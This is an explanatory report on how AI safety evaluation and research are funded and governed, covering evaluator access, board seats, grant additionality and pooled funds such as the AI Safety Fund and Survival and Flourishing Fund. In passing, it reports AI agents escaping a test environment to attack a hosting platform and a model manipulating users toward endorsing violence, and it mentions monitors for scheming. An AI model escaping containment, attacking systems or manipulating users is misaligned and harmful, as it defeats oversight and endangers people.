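# Third-party funding, evaluation access and computing power for AI safety

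## Who supplies money, access and computing power for AI safety, and why use a third party?

AI safety research studies how advanced artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some of this work happens inside developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and consulting firms do the rest. An evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices; some writers prefer "assessor" or "auditor".

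All AI safety work needs money, and most of it also needs computing power and access to the models. Whoever supplies these resources can influence the work by choosing what to give or withhold. A third-party arrangement therefore has an intermediary, instead of the supplier, decide who receives the resources and on what terms.

Such arrangements became a political issue in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer temporarily with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Later that month, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or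 evaluator. As CNBC (2026) reported, the pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and whom they would report to.

### Which way each resource flows

A foundation or a government can pay a developer for safety work by its own staff, or pay outsiders whose findings the developer then uses. For example, FAR.AI, a research group, found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google responded by building its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was raising money for grants to groups like FAR.AI, so its account is not neutral evidence, but the case shows how outside research can change a developer's product without a grant to the developer.

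A developer can also pay the evaluator itself, as a company pays an accounting firm to audit its books. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it brought in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to CNBC, Anthropic said publicly that it would fund the work directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from government or from a pooled fund that has several contributors and is not controlled by any one of them.

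An evaluator provides a service to the developer, but it needs access to the model to test it. For a model already on sale, an ordinary account may be enough. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them, has occasionally tested released models without their developers' involvement. Testing unreleased models or a company's internal safeguards requires more access. OpenAI's list of access for its evaluators covers saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No outsider can obtain these without the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand them. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore includes "deep, secure access to non-public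 information" in its definition of an audit.

AI developers often provide computing power along with access to their models. They meter use in tokens, which are fragments of text, and give some evaluators large numbers of tokens free. Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work, and METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens are compute credits, meaning free or discounted use of models or cloud computers in place of money, and they create some of the same pressure as a fee. METR acknowledged in a disclosure that free computing and its work with nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

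A university or public programme could supply the computers instead. Researchers would then not need a developer's credits to study models that they can copy onto those computers. But the developer of a closed model would still decide who may run it.

### The four decisions

Every arrangement for supplying these resources has to settle who pays, who chooses the evaluator or grantee, who controls access, and who controls publication. Public debate tends to focus on who pays, perhaps because that is the easiest to see.

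In a hypothetical case, a developer pays a testing firm $2 million to find out whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer picked the firm, allows it ten working days with the model, and has a contractual right to approve the report. Critics object that the developer is paying the firm, so a foundation pays the $2 million instead. The developer still picks the firm, sets the ten days and approves the report. If the tests go badly, it can remove the result from the report and invite a different firm next year.

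The foundation's money stops the developer from threatening to leave this year's bill unpaid. If the critics had instead persuaded the developer to keep paying but give up its right of approval, the firm would still have a difficult client, but the public could read the result. On these facts, removing the right of approval looks more valuable than changing who pays.

METR's publication terms changed in 2026 while its source of money stayed the same. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees and waived any right to block their publications, keeping only a right to request the removal of narrow categories of information such as customer data. According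 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, still needed Anthropic's permission that month to publish its narrower reviews.

Control over people matters as well as control over files. In many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the evaluation teams it admitted in November 2026 and chooses which of its staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to treat its tone with some care, but one of the evaluators, Apollo Research, gives a similar picture in an announcement quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI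 formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It does not rule out a flat fee from the developer, but it asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, since NPR found that the firm also works with Anthropic to promote business use of its tools.

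An intermediary can take over payment fairly easily, because a developer or donor need only send the money to it instead. It can also take over the selection of evaluators if the developer agrees to admit whomever it sends. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposed a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them, because it said safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given what METR and FAR.AI have done with released models. The criticism is stronger for unreleased models, but an accreditation body's choices would have no effect there without the developers' consent or the backing of law.

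### Capture, delay and reliance on one government

Intermediaries exist mainly to prevent capture, in which an evaluator, fund or regulator serves the interests of the organisations it should check. A captured evaluator may pick questions that are unlikely to embarrass anyone, or accept a deadline that rules out the harder tests, without taking a bribe or saying anything false. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on more than who pays, and that an auditor must also ask whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

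An intermediary can also fall under the industry's influence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support, and doubted that placing a nonprofit in between removes the influence. His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that any of them altered a finding, and he says he is criticizing the structure and its public legitimacy, whatever the individuals intend. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he added that the evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to put pressure on a current evaluation. Money is less able to resolve this second objection, because a donor cannot promise an evaluator that the developer will invite it back.

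Safeguards against capture tend to delay the resources needed for safety work, because a board has to meet, reviewers have to declare their interests, and lawyers have to agree terms. Release schedules leave little room for this delay. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four, while AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. A fund that took a month to decide on each application would miss such a window, so it would have to commit money to evaluators before anyone knew which model they would be testing.

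Relying on a government to supply everything is risky because its priorities change and it has its own dealings with the developers. In autumn 2026 President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and, CNBC reported, showed no wish to impede the industry's growth. An evaluator funded only by the federal government could reasonably fear for its budget if its tests threatened to slow a release. Hostility between a government and a developer would instead undermine trust in the results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, noted that Anthropic's share prospectus lists a continuing legal fight with the US Department of War as a risk. If the US government alone funded a critical report on Anthropic, many readers would see it as a move in that dispute, however sound the tests were.

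A sympathetic government may also lack the staff. According to Founders Pledge, the European Union's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but not the capacity, and private nonprofits have stepped in to help. METR's supporters include the UK government's AI Security Institute, several foundations, pooled funds and individual donors, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Having varied supporters protects METR if any one government changes its mind, but it offers less protection if many of the private donors have similar interests, a concern Bak-Coleman raises.

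### The difference in size

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR in April 2026 as a 30-person nonprofit, and in October METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, more than 100 times METR's full-time staff.

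In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. This was a large sum for the field, and far more than the $13.6 million METR received in contributions in all of 2024. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, or $71 million in a little over nine hours. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or $71 million in just under sixteen hours. OpenAI's sales then levelled off, and were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

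Computing costs are a better comparison than revenue, most of which a developer spends on things unrelated to safety. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Those two figures imply a total of about $18.8 billion for the period, or $69 million a day. All the money donors promised METR in half a year would cover roughly one day of these expenses. No evaluator could match a developer's computing power with its own funds, which helps explain why even an evaluator that refuses company money accepts free tokens.

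More donations would not close the whole gap. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. It then raised commitments worth more than four times that total, although donors may pay them over several years. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. People with the right skills are scarce, and the developers want to hire them too.

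The table compares the main types of arrangement on the four decisions. It includes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against set safety criteria. Who controls access varies little between arrangements, regardless of who pays.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator or grantee | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
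|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract |
| Donors fund an evaluator that a developer admits | Donors; the developer often adds free tokens | Developer invites, evaluator accepts | Developer | Evaluator, subject to any approval or redaction rights |
| Evaluator tests a released model uninvited | Donors or the evaluator | Evaluator | Developer, through its public terms of use | Evaluator |
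| Outside grant for a developer's own safety staff | Foundation or government | Funder | Developer | Developer, unless the grant provides otherwise |
| Pooled fund for evaluators | Several payers | The fund, if developers accept its choice | Developer, unless it has agreed terms with the fund | Evaluator, within the access contract |
| Licensed verifier (IVO) | Developer, in a market of verifiers | Developer, from those with a licence | Developer, unless the law compels it | Depends on the law and the licence |
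| Public institute | Taxpayers | Government | Developer, unless the law compels it | Government, within any confidentiality agreement |
| Compute programme | Government, cloud company or developer | The programme's reviewers | Developer, for closed models | Researcher, unless the terms of use restrict it |

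## Can outside money pay for safety work inside an AI company?

The most direct way to get more safety work from an AI developer is to give it money for that work. Developers will usually accept, but it is hard to tell afterwards what the money changed. The best-documented attempt is a 2017 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with much less money than it has now.

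### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 the foundation recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. According to the foundation's grant page (Open Philanthropy, 2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. The foundation instead proposed giving general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and having Karnofsky join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the organisation's safety and governance work.

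The foundation valued the seat more than the work that $10 million a year would pay for. It thought that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably matter far more than groups that only study risk. A funder with a seat could respond to events that nobody could plan for in 2017. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

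The page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This disclosure let readers discount the foundation's judgment, but it did not make that judgment independent. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable partners largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication, so it is better evidence of the grant's terms than of its merits.

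Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from a prominent funder of safety work.

### What became of the board seat

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a "capped-profit" company, which could sell stakes to investors but limited their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, so $10 million a year was small by comparison. The nonprofit's board, whose eight members included Karnofsky, kept control of the company.

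Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take his seat. A note beneath the essay disputes that he could have forced the choice, since the agreement about the seat ran for only three years.

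In November 2023, Toner and other directors dismissed Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Toner resigned late that year (Hetzner, 2024), and Inside Philanthropy notes that only Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, remains from the board that removed Altman. Any influence the grant had bought ended within seven years.

It is hard to say what the seat achieved while it lasted. In forum comments, Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that legal limits might prevent a fuller account, and that one director's effect on a board is hard to establish in any case. Moskovitz plausibly describes a useful director, but his money paid for the grant, and outsiders cannot check his account.

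Delaware's attorney general later obtained firmer terms without giving OpenAI anything. When OpenAI restructured again in 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorney general secured a commitment that the corporation's directors would disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit also kept the power to halt a model's release. These terms may be weaker in practice than on paper, because the nonprofit and the corporation had almost identical boards at the time, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But the terms bind whoever sits on the boards, whereas Open Philanthropy's influence depended on one person keeping his board seat.

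Christiano has since joined the nonprofit's board, the OpenAI Foundation announced. So someone with the expertise that Open Philanthropy wanted near OpenAI's decisions is there again, this time because the organisation he helps oversee invited him.

The courts may also be little help to donors who object to a change of course. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued, accusing Altman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the ruling was about timing, it did not settle whether a donor who sued promptly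 could win. The case still suggests that funders should write their conditions into the grant agreement, with dates and a right to stop payment, rather than rely on a shared understanding of the mission.

### Buying shares instead

A safety-minded funder can also invest. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had worried about AI for more than a decade, led the round, and Moskovitz took part, according to Anthropic (2021). The money was for "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" that people could steer and interpret. The investors were paying for both safety research and the large models on which Anthropic meant to do it, without separate funding for each.

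A grant gives the funder whatever the agreement specifies, such as reports, a budget or a board seat, but no share of any profit. An investor owns part of the company, usually has votes, and can negotiate for a board seat. Tallinn did not want a seat himself, but he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, as a director who would represent his concerns, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

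Shares also give the investor a reason to want the company to grow. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* put Anthropic's value at the 2021 round at about $461 million, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gave $623 million. At the price set for its 2026 stock-market debut, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Tallinn's stake is not public, and he told Äripäev that later rounds had diluted it considerably. An investor who bought 1% in 2021 for about $5 million or $6 million, and was later diluted to 0.25%, would still own shares worth $3.75 billion. Almost any investor would think of that sum when judging a proposal to slow AI development.

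Tallinn's own conduct is some evidence that funders with a financial stake may still speak out. While he held the shares, he wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train models, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI research. But his stake did not give him control. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and he told Semafor that his "Plan A" of steering the industry through investment had failed.

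Later shareholders have even less control. Anthropic's public shares carry one vote each, the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

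Shares can also pass to owners who do not care about safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and backed several efforts to reduce AI risk, led Anthropic's next funding round. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic and then collapsed. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's stake was sold for $884 million in 2024 to help repay its customers.

### How much safety work does a grant add?

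A grant's additionality is the safety work that would not have happened without it. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million of its own money on safety next year. A foundation gives it $10 million for safety, and the developer then cuts its own safety spending to $92 million. Total safety spending is now $102 million, so the grant has added $2 million, at a cost to the foundation of $5 per added dollar. The developer can spend the $8 million it saved elsewhere, perhaps on training a larger model.

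This can happen without the developer deceiving anyone. Its finance department may approve fewer of the safety team's other requests once a grant arrives. The calculation also depends on what the developer would have spent without the grant, which nobody can observe and which the developer has a reason to understate.

Funders have several usual remedies, and the same figures show how far each one helps.

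*Ring-fencing* keeps the grant in a separate account that the developer may spend only on safety. The developer can obey this rule, spend all $10 million on safety and still cut $8 million from its own safety budget. The accounts will show how the foundation's money was spent, but total safety spending will still be $102 million.

*Matching* requires the developer to contribute too. If the foundation offers a dollar for every dollar the developer spends on safety, up to $10 million, the developer qualifies with money it already meant to spend. The offer works better if it covers only spending above $100 million. The developer would have to spend $110 million of its own money to collect the full grant, bringing total safety spending to $120 million. If it spent less than $100 million, it would receive nothing.

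*Named projects* tie the grant to a particular piece of work. Tallinn did roughly this in 2020, when he donated money for a specific programme to a technology company he had previously backed. Fortune (2020) called the donation unusual, partly because it was not an investment. Funding a named project adds most when the developer clearly had no plan to do the work, such as turning an internal safety test into a free tool for its competitors. It adds little if the developer takes the engineers from another safety project, so a funder should ask who will do the work and who will replace them.

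*Published baselines* would expose the $8 million cut if the developer stated its safety budget before applying and an accountant checked the figure afterwards. They are the most useful of the four remedies because matching above a threshold also needs a baseline. But a baseline set as a fixed sum soon goes out of date in a fast-growing company. If a developer's research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while its safety spending rises from $100 million to $110 million, it has exceeded its baseline, but safety's share has fallen from 10% to 5.5%. A baseline set as a share of research spending or computing power would show this decline.

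It would still need a definition of safety work, and much of that work also improves the product. Christiano did foundational research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique came out of alignment research, and it also helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A developer could reclassify a large team from "product" to "safety" and report a rise in safety work without changing what anyone does.

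### Do such grants subsidise capabilities?

Critics say that money for a developer's safety work ends up helping it build more powerful models. This can happen because safety research overlaps with product research, or because the developer spends the freed $8 million on building them. An endorsement from a safety funder may also help a company recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away, and that benefit would not appear in any budget.

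Moskovitz doubted that the grant to OpenAI had sped up AI at all. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thinks OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner instead, or its first donors would have given more. One objection is that research is unpredictable, so extra money buys extra attempts at a result that will impress investors. Moskovitz was unconvinced, because while on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had watched it raise money with a good story and smaller milestones.

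He may well be right, but if other people would have supplied the $30 million anyway, the money added almost nothing to OpenAI's safety work either. The case for the grant then depends entirely on Karnofsky's board seat, which was Open Philanthropy's justification in 2017, and on the influence it brought, which Moskovitz himself says is hard to establish.

Tallinn gave a different defence of his investments, telling Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" so that companies would answer to investors who worried about the risks. This works only if a company needs a limited amount of money. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the whole 2021 round was less than a thousandth of that. Early investors may have shaped the company's habits, and Tallinn still considered it the most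 safety-conscious laboratory he had seen. But the early investors did not keep other money out, and Tallinn had recognised from the start that a new laboratory might intensify competition, which he called "proliferation".

### What can money still buy?

In 2023 Anthropic's revenue was $41 million, so a $10 million grant would have equalled almost a quarter of it. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.29 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the same grant would have equalled about 0.06%. Anthropic also held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. If such a company leaves a $10 million safety project undone, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. It may lack the staff or spare computing power, or its managers may not want the project done, and a grant does little to change any of these.

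A funder also could not repeat the 2017 deal now. At Anthropic's debut price, $30 million would buy about 0.002% of the company. Outside money might still pay for work that benefits outsiders more than the developer, such as documenting an internal tool well enough for others to use it. But the funder would rely on the developer's goodwill, and a developer with that much goodwill could pay for the work itself. When a company is this large, the same money probably does more good as grants to outside researchers.

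The case is stronger for small developers. A company with $41 million in revenue may be unable to afford a safety team, so a grant could pay for safety staff it would not otherwise hire, and the funder might obtain real rights in return. The danger of subsidising capabilities is also greater, because money that keeps a small company in business supports all of its research. A funder can reduce that danger by paying an outside group to do the safety work on the developer's models, or by releasing money only as new safety staff start work.

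Open-weight developers publish the trained model itself, which anyone can then download, run and alter. Some are small, while others belong to very large technology companies that, like Anthropic, do not need grants. Once a model is public, a funder can pay independent researchers to study it. The developer's own safety work matters most before release, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards. Until then, it can still remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish. A grant to a small developer would therefore do the most good if it paid for this earlier work and made the final instalment depend on the developer completing its safety tests before publication.

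## How have shared funds for safety research worked?

When one company or foundation pays for outside research, it usually picks the researchers too. Pooled funds are meant to separate funding research from choosing who does it. AI safety has had two: the AI Safety Fund, which four developers helped start in 2023, and the Alignment Project, which a British government institute started in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now relies on one donor but divides the choice of grantees among a dozen people.

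### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on the safety of advanced models. The money came from the four companies, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered it. The fund was not fully separate from the companies, even at the start, because Meridian planned to draw on their technical and operational expertise, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023).

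The first round of grants, in April 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached, without an open competition, to develop new methods of testing models' capabilities and risks. The fund promised to make the results public but would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. So the four companies funded the research without giving researchers any extra access to models.

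For its second round, the fund held open calls in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (AI-made text, images or sound). In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. That December, 11 months after the last call closed, the Forum named 11 grantees who had received a total of more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. Their projects were chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

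The transfer changed who chooses the grantees, one of the four decisions that every arrangement has to settle. The payers stayed the same, the developers already controlled access to their models, and nothing published suggests that grantees lost control of their findings. But the Forum, whose members include the largest AI developers, now decides who receives those developers' money. In a notice about the move, the AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may well help the Forum spot useful research, but Meridian's role was meant to loosen it.

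There is no public evidence that the transfer changed the grants. Researchers submitted their proposals while Meridian was still in charge, and the Forum has not explained how much of the reviewing Meridian had finished. The second round was more competitive than the first, but this cannot be credited to the Forum because the fund had planned open calls since April 2024. The choice of winners does not look timid either. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people supervising it. FAR.AI and SecureBio, which both look for dangerous behaviour in the donors' models, also received grants. A fair test of the transfer's effect would need a round that the Forum designed and judged by itself, preferably with the reviewers' scores published.

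That round may never be large. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money, a sum it did not state, on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". The fund was originally meant to support and expand the whole field. A narrower aim makes sense for a small remainder, but it also gives whoever defines an "urgent bottleneck" more control over what researchers study. As of June 2026, the Forum had listed no news of the fund since the December awards.

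The fund's donors were reasonably varied, though half were companies whose models the grantees would study. The fund did not operate consistently. It made two rounds of grants in more than two years, and its manager changed in the middle of the second. The donors could have reduced the disruption by naming a second independent administrator in the founding agreement. Anyone who wants the fund to pay evaluators as well would have to appoint one first.

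### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Seven months later the total had reached £27 million. *The Alignment Project* lists 16 supporters, including Canadian and Australian public bodies, several philanthropies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

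OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for roughly 12 projects of average size. The company said its money would not influence how the institute selected projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The timing makes this easier to believe, because OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026, just as the institute announced the first awards, and described the money as a way to support more projects that had already passed review. OpenAI had little chance to influence the selection that late, but it might have more influence over a later round if the institute hoped for a second gift.

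The institute ran the selection in two stages. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, scored each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and team strength, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, about one in 13 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who want to make model training more predictable.

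An expert advisory board leads the project, and some of its members have ties to developers. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. A third member, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 awards. According to the institute, the reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in it. But neither the institute nor the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* explained how the project handles such conflicts or said whether anyone had stepped aside.

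Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power. DIGIT reported that the project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch, and that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic provided the computing resources. The project can also offer credits for using companies' models through their programming interfaces. Like METR's free tokens, these credits come from companies whose products the recipients may study.

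In February the institute promised that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By mid-August it had closed applications and said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. A researcher who missed the September 2025 deadline would therefore probably wait more than 15 months for another chance. Having sixteen supporters protects the project if one leaves, but they could not keep it on schedule because a single government institute decides when to hold a round.

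### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises wealthy donors on grants, mostly for reducing risks to humanity's long-term future. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants, all of it Jaan Tallinn's money and much of it for AI safety, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Its method, the S-process, gives several people separate control over parts of the budget, so they do not have to agree.

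An organisation first applies for a speculation grant, a small early payment from a group of trusted individuals whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers have chosen. Receiving one guarantees consideration in the main round. In that round, several "recommenders" each estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The value of extra money usually falls as an applicant receives more, since its best uses for money come first. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers. The donor also states how much he values letting each recommender direct money. A computer program then distributes the budget, taking turns among the recommenders and spending each one's share where that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

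Suppose a donor gives three recommenders, Ana, Ben and Chloe, $100,000 each to divide between a laboratory and a policy group. On each turn, the program allocates $50,000 from one recommender's share. The recommenders have scored the first, second, third and fourth $50,000 that each applicant might receive, from any source, as follows.

| Recommender | Laboratory | Policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
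| Ben | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 3, 1 |
| Chloe | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 2, 1 |

Ana gives her first $50,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives his to the policy group. Each applicant now has $50,000. Chloe scores a second payment to the policy group at 4 and one to the laboratory at 3, so she pays the policy group. In the next round, Ana again pays the laboratory and Ben again pays the policy group. Chloe scores a third payment to the laboratory at 2 and a fourth to the policy group at 1, so this time she pays the laboratory. Each applicant ends with $150,000.

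If Ana had controlled the whole $300,000, she would have given the laboratory at least $200,000. Exaggerating her first score, from 10 to 1,000 for example, would not have changed the result, because her scores direct only her own $100,000. Ben thinks the laboratory is worthless, but he cannot veto it. The fund does not want recommenders to have a veto, and has described the process as favouring projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

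In 2025, the fund recommended $754,000 for SecureBio, all of it from the six recommenders on its main panel and none from the two smaller panels, which concentrated on fairness and freedom. The $548,000 recommended for METR came from all three panels and from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's valuations. The fund uses this simulated recommender to give some money to applicants with broad but moderate support.

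The donor can still shape the result by choosing how much money each recommender directs. If the donor in the example had given Ana $200,000 and the other two $50,000 each, the laboratory would have received $200,000 and the policy group $100,000, with no change in anyone's scores. In the real round, the fund had expected the freedom and fairness panels to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the three fairness recommenders $1.8 million. The fund did not explain the gap, but one that wide would be hard to produce if Tallinn had valued the two panels' judgment equally. He could also adjust the final amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, $9.62 million of the $21.29 million total for the second half of 2023 came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that he had asked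 the fund to include.

The number of donors has fallen from three in the second half of 2021, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement*, to two by late 2023, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Since 2025, Tallinn has been the only one. The fund has tried to offset this with matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too. They made up $9.71 million of the 2025 total, including $428,000 of the amount recommended for METR. These pledges push grantees to find other supporters, but a group that fails to find them loses part of its grant.

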